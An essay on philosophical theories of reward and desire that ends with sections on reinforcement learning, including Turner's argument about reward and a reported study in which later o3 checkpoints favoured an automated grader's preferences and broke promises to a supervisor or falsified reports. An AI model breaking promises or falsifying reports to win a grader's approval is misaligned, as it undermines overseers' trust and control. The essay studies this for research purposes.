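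Suppose a football fan hears a false report that his team has won. His brain registers a large reward, but he hasn't had the reward he cares about, which is the win. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that the organisation of his brain determines that a win is a reward for him, but that he can still be wrong that his team has won. His reward signal can then be mistaken about whether a reward has arrived, but not about what counts as one.

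### Marge and Homer

Pober compares Homer with Marge, who has never tasted frog legs and finds the thought of them disgusting. She tries some at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, loves them, and orders them on later occasions. Her reward system plausibly predicted no reward from frog legs but received one, whereas Homer's predicted a reward from the candy bar and received none.

Arpaly and Schroeder think that to desire something is to be organised to respond to it as a reward when it arrives. This seems to imply that Marge had wanted frog legs all along, and that Homer hadn't wanted a Milky Way since childhood, even while his mouth was watering. Pober thinks both conclusions are wrong.

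Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that Marge and Homer misjudge what they already want. Marge may always have wanted things that taste like chicken, without knowing that frog legs do. Homer may want a taste he remembers and wrongly believe the bar will provide it. Pober accepts that this reply is consistent, but objects that it doesn't give Marge and Homer the desires they seem to have. The reply works better for Homer, who would probably agree that he was after the taste. If Marge loved frog legs for a flavour unlike anything she had eaten before, Arpaly and Schroeder would have to say she had always wanted a flavour she couldn't have imagined.

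On Pober's revised theory, to desire something is to have a reward system that predicts it will be rewarding. The desire is a lasting state in which the system responds to cues it has learned to associate with the thing. For example, Schultz's monkeys wanted juice because their reward systems responded to signs of juice, such as the light. So Homer did want the Milky Way, and Marge began to want frog legs only after tasting them.

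The reward system's predictions are distinct from the agent's beliefs. Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish intellectual expectations, which are beliefs, from visceral ones, such as the feeling that goes with a watering mouth. Pober takes visceral expectations to be signs of what the reward system predicts. On his theory, a smoker who believes that his next cigarette will be disappointing still wants it if his reward system predicts the opposite.

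Pober's theory of desire also affects the dispute over reward. If wanting something consists in predicting that it will be rewarding, then wanting it can't be what makes it a reward. Frog legs were a reward for Marge before she wanted them, which counts against the goal-based account. The theory also conflicts with Arpaly and Schroeder's view that to desire something is to constitute it as a reward. But it is compatible with the learning-signal account of reward. It sounds wrong to say that Marge had always wanted frog legs, but not to say that they would have been a reward for her if she had tried them sooner.

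### The timing argument

Pober doesn't rest the theory on judgements about Marge and Homer. The main argument is about when the reward system does what, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Desires are states of the reward system.
2. A desire that moves someone to get a thing is active before they get it.
3. The calculation of received reward responds to a thing only once it arrives, whereas the calculation of expected reward can respond beforehand.
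4. So a desire that moves someone to act is activity in the calculation of expected reward. (From 1, 2 and 3)
5. A desire that someone has while asleep is the inactive form of the desire that moves them when awake, just as an unlit bulb is the same bulb that later lights up.
6. So the desires people have while asleep are also states of the calculation of expected reward. (From 4 and 5)

Arpaly and Schroeder accept premise 1, and premise 2 is hard to deny. Premise 3 fits the shift from juice to light in Schultz's recordings. A reward system that treated imagined juice as juice received would teach an animal to imagine juice instead of getting it. This counts against the objection that people can picture a thing before they get it, and that picturing it might trigger the calculation of received reward.

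Premise 5 is easier to resist. A woman's allergy to wasp stings may explain why she tenses up when she hears buzzing, but the tension isn't an active form of the allergy. The allergy is a readiness to react to a sting, and she has learned to fear wasps from past reactions. Arpaly and Schroeder can say something similar about the monkeys. A monkey's desire for juice is its readiness to respond to juice as a reward. Because of that readiness, it learned to expect reward when it saw the light, and the expectation then moved it to reach. The drawback of this reply is that the desire itself never directly moves the monkey to do anything. Pober thinks this puts desire too far from action.

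### Can a desire be false?

Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with predictions of reward but rejected the idea because, they argue, desires can't be true or false the way predictions can. If someone wants sunshine tomorrow and it rains, she is unlucky, but her desire wasn't false.

Pober replies with a distinction from the philosopher Bence Nanay between what a mental state represents and how the agent uses it. Suppose you believe it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, and you also want it to be. The belief and the desire have the same content, which is true if the sun shines, but they differ in what you should do if it doesn't. You should revise the belief, but the desire would give you a reason to switch on a machine that controlled the weather, if you had one. So a desire can have the content of a prediction as long as the agent doesn't treat it as a belief.

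This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the Boston example concerns the wrong content. On Pober's theory, wanting sunshine involves predicting that sunshine will be rewarding, not that the sun will shine. The reward system does revise this prediction much as we revise beliefs. When Homer finds the bar too sweet, his brain lowers its estimate of how rewarding such bars are. Pober would do better to say that the state both moves Homer to buy the bar and changes to fit what he finds when he eats it.

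Arpaly and Schroeder's premise that desires are never true or false is also open to doubt. McCormack (2023) compares two theories that contradict it, because both imply that desires can be incorrect. The first, defended by Alex Gregory, holds that a desire to do something is a belief that one has a reason to do it. The second holds that a desire represents doing something as good in some respect, much as perception represents things as being a certain way.

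### What a signal could be wrong about

Pober accepts that expectations of reward can be false but agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that the received-reward signal can't be. Carruthers thinks pleasure itself can also misrepresent. In *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023), he argues against the philosophers Luca Barlassina and Hayward, who hold that a pleasant experience contains the command "more of me!" and an unpleasant one the command "less of me!". Commands can be unwise but not false, so on their view pleasure can't misrepresent in the way Carruthers thinks it can.

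Carruthers replies that pleasure guides choice and learning as it does because it carries information about adaptive value, and that on leading theories of representation this is enough for pleasure to represent that value. He also points out that people stare at gruesome accidents. If displeasure were a command to have less of the experience, it should turn their attention away, but it makes sense for a representation of something bad to attract attention. This argument isn't decisive, since curiosity could keep people looking despite such a command.

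One of Carruthers's examples shows how such a representation could be false. Someone eats chicken salad, wakes up vomiting, and can't bear the thought of chicken for weeks. If a virus caused the vomiting, then on his theory her disgust misrepresents the chicken. Likewise, a sweet drink with no nourishment could give her pleasure that represents the drink's adaptive value as higher than it is. But on the pleasure account the drink is still a reward, because she enjoys it, even though her pleasure misrepresents how good it is for her.

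### Reward signals as evidence

De Font-Reaulx holds that reward signals are evidence about a separate quantity that the mind estimates and tries to achieve, which he calls basic value. His view, evidentialism, treats reward signals like signals from the retina. Light from a tree produces a signal in the eye, which the brain uses to represent how far away the tree is. Similarly, food produces a reward signal, which the brain uses to represent how valuable the food is.

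He suggests "true reward" as another name for basic value. In that sense, something can trigger reward signals without being a true reward. Reflection can also correct an estimate without any new reward signal. In his example, someone wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less.

Evidentialism has an answer to the regress of goals. On this view, a child's goal has always been to achieve basic value, and when she comes to care about fairness, she only revises her estimate of how much basic value it has.

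De Font-Reaulx makes the proposal precise with a small model. In standard models of reinforcement learning, the agent learns from and tries to accumulate the same number. In his model, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value of each step the agent takes. The agent never observes θ, but it receives signals that it can use to work out which values of θ are likely. Writing online as paul dfr, he describes the standard model as the special case in which the signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows that it is.

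The agent doesn't need to reason about θ to learn well. It can put the signal into the ordinary prediction-error rule as if it were the reward. If it keeps a separate estimate for each situation, its estimates will settle on the right values as long as the signals are correct on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation, a is the agent's action, s′ is the resulting situation, and o is the signal. The left side is the average signal for that step, and the right side is the step's basic value. Suppose a certain meal has a basic value of 5 and produces signals of 3, 6, 4 and 7 on four occasions. Each signal is wrong, but they average 5, so errors like these will cancel out over many meals.

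Learning fails if the signals are wrong in a consistent direction. In de Font-Reaulx's example, healthy eating is what matters, but the signal responds to sugar. If a sweet drink has a basic value of 1 and its signals average 8, the agent's estimate will settle near 8, and drinking more won't correct it. A more sophisticated agent could correct the mistake by considering that its signals might be tracking sugar, but it would need other evidence of what matters. For example, a calorie label is evidence against eating a donut only for someone who already believes that health bears on basic value.

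### What basic value is

A tree is some distance away whether or not anyone looks at it, but it is much less clear what makes a donut's basic value 1 and not 8. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and says he isn't committed to values that exist independently of minds. His example is Kurt, who tries to achieve holiness. Kurt's estimates of how holy things are can explain everything he does, even if nothing in the world is holy.

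That is fair as an explanation of Kurt's behaviour, but it leaves open when his signals are mistaken. If holiness doesn't exist, then either all his estimates are wrong or there is nothing for them to be right or wrong about. This problem doesn't arise in the model, because whoever writes it down chooses a value for θ. For a real person, something else has to determine θ. Adaptive value could do so, as it does for Carruthers, but then a couple who enjoy a childless life may be getting misleading signals about it. If the person's own deepest desires determine θ instead, evidentialism becomes a version of the goal-based account and faces the same regress.

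*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts something like Kurt's position for everyone. It compares human values to a fictional character. People can have beliefs about Harry Potter and learn more about him, even though they only encounter him in books and films, and they learn about their own values through reward signals in the same way. But an author decides what is true of Harry Potter, and it isn't obvious who or what decides what a person's values are. A commenter on the post offers a simpler explanation, that the brain treats reward only as evidence of where to find more reward. The signal could then still mislead an agent, but only about future signals.

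### Triggering the signal directly

An electrode or a drug that triggers a reward signal directly should be the clearest case of a false one, if reward signals can be false. In *Dopamine builds and reveals reward-associated latent behavioral attractors*, researchers made dopamine cells in mice respond to light, then put the mice in a round arena with three unmarked spots. Reaching a spot switched on the light for half a second, but never twice in a row at the same spot. The mice learned to run between the spots faster and by shorter routes, although no food or water was available. Unlike the stimulation in Greenstreet's experiment, this drew the animals to places.

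It isn't obvious which signal the light imitates, but if dopamine cells signal prediction errors, activating them should imitate an error rather than a received reward. This matters because even Arpaly and Schroeder can allow that a prediction error may be false. An electrode could produce an error of 1 when the reward was exactly as expected.

The two possibilities affect learning differently. If the light acts like a received reward of 1, the expectation levels off near 1, as Juan's does with his partner's smiles. If the light produces an error of 1 every time, whatever the animal expected, then at Juan's learning rate the expectation rises to 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and keeps rising. The second possibility could explain why, on the reading that Pober shares with Arpaly and Schroeder, an addict's reward system consistently predicts more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. Disappointments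 should correct this prediction, but they won't if the drug produces a positive error each time. Pober says this reading takes "some liberty" with Berridge and Robinson's data.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers matched the strength of the stimulation to the effect of a small drop of water. They then gave five mice an odour, followed by stimulation on three-quarters of trials. Over time, the mice's dopamine rose at the odour, dipped when the stimulation failed to come, and rose less in response to stimulation they expected. Their brains had learned to predict the stimulation much as they would predict water. This suggests that the stimulation acted as a reward the mice received, rather than as an error that expectation can't reduce. An earlier study had not found this pattern.

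Other results fit the idea of a false error better. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, discuss a study in which dopamine drove learning by producing a prediction error, not simply by making the reward seem more valuable. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) reports that when researchers stimulated mice's dopamine cells during various cues, the mice licked in anticipation after cues that came before a real reward, but rarely after cues that didn't. The stimulation evidently didn't make them expect a drink.

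### A real reward, a false one or none

On the strengthening account, the light is a real reward for the mice in the arena because it strengthens their running to the three spots. A strengthening theorist therefore rejects the idea that the light fooled them. That seems acceptable for mice, but a recovering addict may say that the drug tricked her brain. The theorist has to take her to mean that the drug was bad for her, or that she wishes she had never taken it.

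The answer is less clear on the learning-signal account, even though that account is built around the signal. For Schroeder, something is a reward if representing it tends to produce the signal. The light produces the signal without the mouse representing anything, so nothing seems to have been a reward for the mouse. But if the received-reward signal fixes how much reward an animal gets, and the mouse's brain treats the light like a drop of water, then the mouse got as much reward as it would from a drop of water. Schroeder could drop the requirement of representation, but then a seizure in the right cells would be a reward. Or he could say that the mouse's brain registers a reward that never came, like the brain of the misinformed football fan. The second answer is better, but it means giving up the claim that the received-reward signal can't be mistaken.

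Drugs are a harder case than electrodes for Arpaly and Schroeder's theory. Pober reports that they accept that addicts intrinsically desire their drug, though less strongly than their behaviour suggests. Their theory then requires that representing the drug contribute directly to the reward signal, but much of that signal seems to come from the drug's chemical effects.

On the pleasure account, the light is a reward if the mice enjoy it. Their running doesn't show whether they do, since Lamb's volunteers worked for morphine they couldn't tell from a placebo. An enjoyable drug is also a real reward on this account. Carruthers can add that the pleasure misrepresents the drug's adaptive value, which is much of what the recovering addict means. The drawback is that a user with an electrode in the right place could have a life full of real rewards while achieving nothing she cares about.

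A goal-based theorist can avoid that result. Suppose an electrode gives a novelist the signal she would normally get from finishing her book. If she wants to finish the book, she has received no reward, and the signal misrepresents her progress. If she only wants the feeling, the reward is real. This matches what most people would say about her, but it doesn't help explain the mice's case, because they had no goal involving the light until the light had already affected them.

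De Font-Reaulx holds that the electrode produces misleading evidence. He compares it to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know where it comes from. Lorell makes a similar point about an aversion known to be hard-wired. The hard-wiring explains a low reward signal without implying anything about the person's values, as a sprinkler explains a wet lawn without implying that it rained. An agent that understood this would have no reason to seek out the electrode, because stimulating itself would only spoil its evidence. De Font-Reaulx notes that people regard compulsive scrolling through bad news as pathological and can resist it when they reflect.

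The mice don't count against de Font-Reaulx's view, because they have no way of finding out about the light. Addicts are a harder case, because many know that the drug acts directly on their brains and still want it. He can answer that illusions persist too, since two equal lines can still look unequal after we have measured them. But people who have measured the lines act on the measurement, whereas addicts who know how the drug works still take it. An experimenter could test the comparison by telling people which of their reward signals were artificial. If they still learned as much from those signals as before, reward signals would be much less like evidence than he thinks.

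## Reward in artificial reinforcement learning

Schroeder's learning signal and de Font-Reaulx's model of basic value both come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn by trial and error. In that field, a reward is a number. At each step the program, which researchers call the agent, gets a description of its situation and chooses an action. It then gets a reward and a description of the new situation. Its task is to maximise its total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

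A programmer who wants a robot to collect empty cans might give it 1 for each can and 0 otherwise. For a robot in a maze, researchers often give −1 for every step, so that the quickest escape earns the highest total. We can therefore infer little from the size of a single number. If a program learns by comparing each number with the average of recent ones, a choice between 1 and 0 has the same effect on its learning as a choice between −1 and −2.

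### A number from outside the agent

By convention, the reward signal comes from the agent's environment. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* that an agent that could change its own reward signal could get the highest possible total by treating whatever happened as maximally rewarding, and would have nothing to learn. Gershman's worry about perpetual bliss is the same, but reinforcement learning theory rules the problem out by definition. The agent may know exactly how its rewards are calculated, but it can influence them only through its actions.

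Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside its body, although this description makes rewards sound like the gold star that the teacher hands over. The agent of the theory is only the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward. The rest of the animal belongs to the agent's environment, including the part of its nervous system that evaluates what happens. A pat on the head can trigger a reward signal, as can water if the animal is thirsty, and even a memory can trigger one without any outside event. Barto therefore prefers to call the number a "reward signal" and leaves the word "reward" for things like food.

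Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that researchers can often treat the same processing step as part of the agent or as part of its environment. Basic quantities in the theory, such as the reward expected from a situation, depend on that choice.

### Which account the convention favours

The convention that rewards come from outside the agent implies only that no state of the learning component can make something a reward. For the whole animal, the convention fits the agent-based account quite well, because the animal's thirst and nervous system determine whether water produces a positive number. Rusanen and colleagues call the rule that assigns the numbers a property of the organism, even though it is technically external to the agent. They add that two agents in the same world can have different rules without either rule being more accurate.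 De Font-Reaulx would disagree, since he thinks reward signals can be misleading evidence of value.

A strengthening theorist can still say that thirst only explains how water gets its power to strengthen behaviour, but the convention is awkward for this theorist too. A program that chooses at random and never learns still receives rewards, and researchers can compare it with other programs by how much reward each collects. The number can't strengthen anything in such a program, but it counts as a reward because whoever set the problem made it the quantity to maximise.

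Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals as maximising the total of the numbers a program receives as reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among three implicit assumptions that the field should reconsider. The hypothesis sounds more like the goal-based account, but the goal may belong only to the person who set the problem. Even if the hypothesis is true, it shows only that someone can express any goal as a reward number, not that a program receiving the number has that goal. A farmer can score hens by the eggs they lay without the hens trying to raise their scores.

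### A program that balances a pole

Tan argues that some programs do constitute things as rewards. The example is a program that must keep a pole upright on a cart by moving the cart left or right. It has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that evaluates them, and it repeats four steps:

1. The critic estimates how much reward each move will bring, given how the pole is leaning.
2. The actor chooses a move at random, with better odds for the move that has the higher estimate.
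3. The cart moves, and the critic turns the pole's new position into a number, r, which is the reward received.
4. The critic subtracts its estimate from r and revises the estimate by a fraction of this prediction error.

Suppose the pole is leaning right, both estimates are 0.5, and the actor chooses each move with probability proportional to its estimate. The actor moves right, the pole straightens, and r is 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for moving right rises to 0.75, so the chance of moving right the next time the pole leans right is 0.75/1.25, or 60%. If the actor moves left that time and r is 0, the estimate for moving left falls to 0.25 and the chance of moving right rises to 75%.

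Tan's conclusion also requires the program to have representations, because an agent must be able to represent something to constitute it as a reward. To show that the program has them, Tan uses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, on which internal states get their meaning from how they help a system perform a task. The system must bring about some outcome reliably in varied conditions. The program does this, since it straightens the pole whichever way the pole leans, whereas a cart that always moved right would not. Something must also have stabilised this success, such as natural selection or learning from feedback. This excludes a ball bouncing around in a box, which may always get out through a hole eventually, but only by accident. Finally, the system must have internal states that correlate with conditions relevant to the task, and it must use these correlations. The prediction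 error correlates perfectly with the difference between r and the estimate, because the program calculates it by subtraction, and the program uses it to make better choices.

Tan concludes that the program represents r as a reward. A high r makes the program more likely to repeat the move that produced it. If the critic instead subtracted r from its estimate, the program would come to prefer moves that produced a low r. If Tan is right, the program has desires by Arpaly and Schroeder's definition.

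The most doubtful premise is that the program exploits the prediction error as information about reward. To defend it, Tan says that the program operates so as to maximise the reward it receives, and admits that this is "presupposed". But the argument was meant to show that r is a reward for the program and not just a number that its designers call one. Without this assumption, Shea's theory seems to imply that r more plausibly represents the position of the pole than a reward, because the task is to keep the pole upright and r helps by going up when the pole straightens.

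Tan also seems to pick the wrong thing as the reward. The number r is a signal, like the activity in a football fan's head when his team wins. The pole's staying up corresponds to the win. In the system Tan describes, the pole's staying up does count as a reward on the learning-signal account, because the critic calculates r from a description of the pole's position.

But Barto distinguishes two critics that Tan treats as one. One is in the agent's environment and issues the reward signal, while the other is inside the agent and only predicts reward. If we divide the pole-balancing program this way, the agent's representation of the pole affects its predictions, but r comes from outside the agent. Whether the agent makes anything a reward then depends on whether the few lines of code that calculate r belong to it. It would be strange if a programmer could give a program desires by moving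 those lines from one file to another. With an animal, we can at least use the boundary of its body to decide what belongs to it, as Barto does, but a program has no body.

### Only an instruction

One could instead hold that r doesn't represent anything and is only an instruction for changing the program. Tan accepts part of this view, holding that the size of the prediction error instructs the program to adjust its estimate by a proportional amount, while its sign describes whether the reward was higher or lower than the estimate. A sceptic can say that the error only instructs, because the program will behave the same way whether or not the sign also describes something. Rusanen and colleagues make a similar point about robots, where feedback from the outside world may cause changes without representing anything. But they think that a program's estimates of future reward represent its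 goals, so someone can believe that these programs have representations without believing that r is one of them.

The instruction view fits the strengthening account, which never required an agent to represent its rewards. It is also less damaging to Arpaly and Schroeder than to Tan, because the learning signal in their theory is already much like an instruction. Their theory requires the agent to represent the thing that is rewarding, such as the upright pole, but not to represent it as a reward. For Schroeder, the hypothalamus monitors blood sugar without classifying it as anything. Tan would do better to argue only that the program represents the pole.

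### What training produces

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) uses the instruction view to argue that programs trained by reward usually won't come to pursue reward. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" misleads people into thinking an agent must value what it receives. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the routines that led to it, such as recognising trash and grasping it. Later the robot discovers what the button does. It could press the button itself, but this would only make it more inclined to press buttons, and nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that.

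Turner responds to the objection that the training could have strengthened thoughts about reward instead of thoughts about trash. If the robot had always worked in a blue room, Turner argues, the training could equally have strengthened thoughts about blue walls, but nobody expects the robot to pursue blue walls. Training selects for programs that get a lot of reward, but it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward, such as putting trash away. Evolution similarly selected animals for reproductive success without making them pursue it above everything else.

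Turner accepts that an agent can come to pursue reward. Someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may become more motivated by reward, and Turner thinks many people do care about reward to some degree. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. He doubts that training will normally produce one.

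In a later note, Turner limited the argument to methods that directly adjust how a program tends to act, without using a model of the world to plan. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The pole-balancing program may be an example, since it chooses moves by the reward it expects from them. Turner also grants that, under certain mathematical conditions, some algorithms are guaranteed to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, such an agent would eventually travel there to take it. But he argues that real agents don't meet these conditions, because trying every action at least once would soon kill them.

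If Turner is right about the robot, the accounts disagree about what its reward is. On the strengthening account, the button press is a reward because it strengthens what the robot did. On the goal-based account, having the trash in the can is a reward if the robot wants this for its own sake. The disagreement is sharper if the developers switch off learning before they put the robot to use. The robot keeps tidying, but nothing strengthens its behaviour or produces a learning signal, so it has no rewards on the learning-signal account. A tidy room could still be a reward on the goal-based account.

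### Siding with the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether training language models with reward can make them pursue reward. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied models trained using scores from an automated grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model trying to score well behaves like one trying to do what the developers intend.

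To separate the two, the researchers gave models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leaders prefer double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies then used the style that their documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preference rather than that of OpenAI's leaders. The documents had to describe both parties, because in early trials a model that learned what one party wanted often inferred that the others wanted it too. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

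Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. The versions differed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the later ones hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

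In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Beliefs from the documents | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |

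After learning that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, the late version broke its promise about as often as it had before the extra training. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made a large difference. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports.

These results count against a general claim that training by reward won't make a system aim at reward. They fit Turner's view of how training works much better, since the scores could have strengthened a disposition to work out what the grader scores highly and do it. He had also allowed for something like this in programs trained on many kinds of task, where thoughts about reward can help with every task while thoughts about mazes help only with mazes. He had not yet analysed models that learn from text before they learn from rewards, and such models may already have learned what a grader is.

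The study covers a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and something that the researchers didn't test may motivate the models more. But it does show that what causes an agent to learn can differ from what the agent pursues. The grader's scores were already training the early version, which was influenced much less by what it believed the grader wanted. The results are compatible with a strengthening theorist's view that the scores were rewards all along and the model later began to pursue them, and with a goal-based theorist's view that the grader's approval became a reward only when the model began to want it.

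### Approval, desire and welfare

The goal-based description also requires the model to want approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish this from wanting approval as a means, for example to avoid modification. Researchers could adapt Parkinson's test with the rats and the sugar water by convincing the late version that a grader's scores no longer affect its training or anything else it might care about. If it only wanted approval as a means, it would then have no reason to keep pleasing that grader, so taking on new tasks to please the grader would be evidence that it wanted approval for its own sake.

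Even this would not show that the model desires approval on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, because its representation of approval would have to contribute directly to a positive learning signal. In the training run, the scores came from the grader, not from the model's representation of having pleased it. Arpaly and Schroeder could accept that the model lacks this desire, as they can accept that Quinn's Radioman lacks a desire to turn on radios. But Radioman only turned on radios, whereas the late version adapts its behaviour to whatever it believes will win approval. It seems odd to deny that such a system wants approval while granting, as Tan does, that a pole-balancer has desires.

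Whether rewards can make a program's existence go better or worse is a further question. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) argues that even simple learning programs have a very small but nonzero moral importance. He thinks that sentience comes in degrees and that these programs carry out simplified versions of important operations in animal brains that are relevant to wellbeing. He imagines a robot that compares its light, warmth and energy with their usual levels and broadcasts the largest deviation to the rest of its program. On one theory of consciousness, a reward far above average would be conscious pleasure for this robot, and one far below would be pain. Tomasik considers the robot marginally sentient, though he expects most people to disagree.

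The robot responds to deviations from the average, so it makes no difference whether its programmer writes the rewards as 1 and 0 or as −1 and −2. But this doesn't show that the deviations feel like anything. Barto notes that feelings are not part of the standard theory of reinforcement learning, and the experiments with o3 measured only what the model did. On the pleasure account, it is therefore an open question whether any of these programs has ever received a reward.
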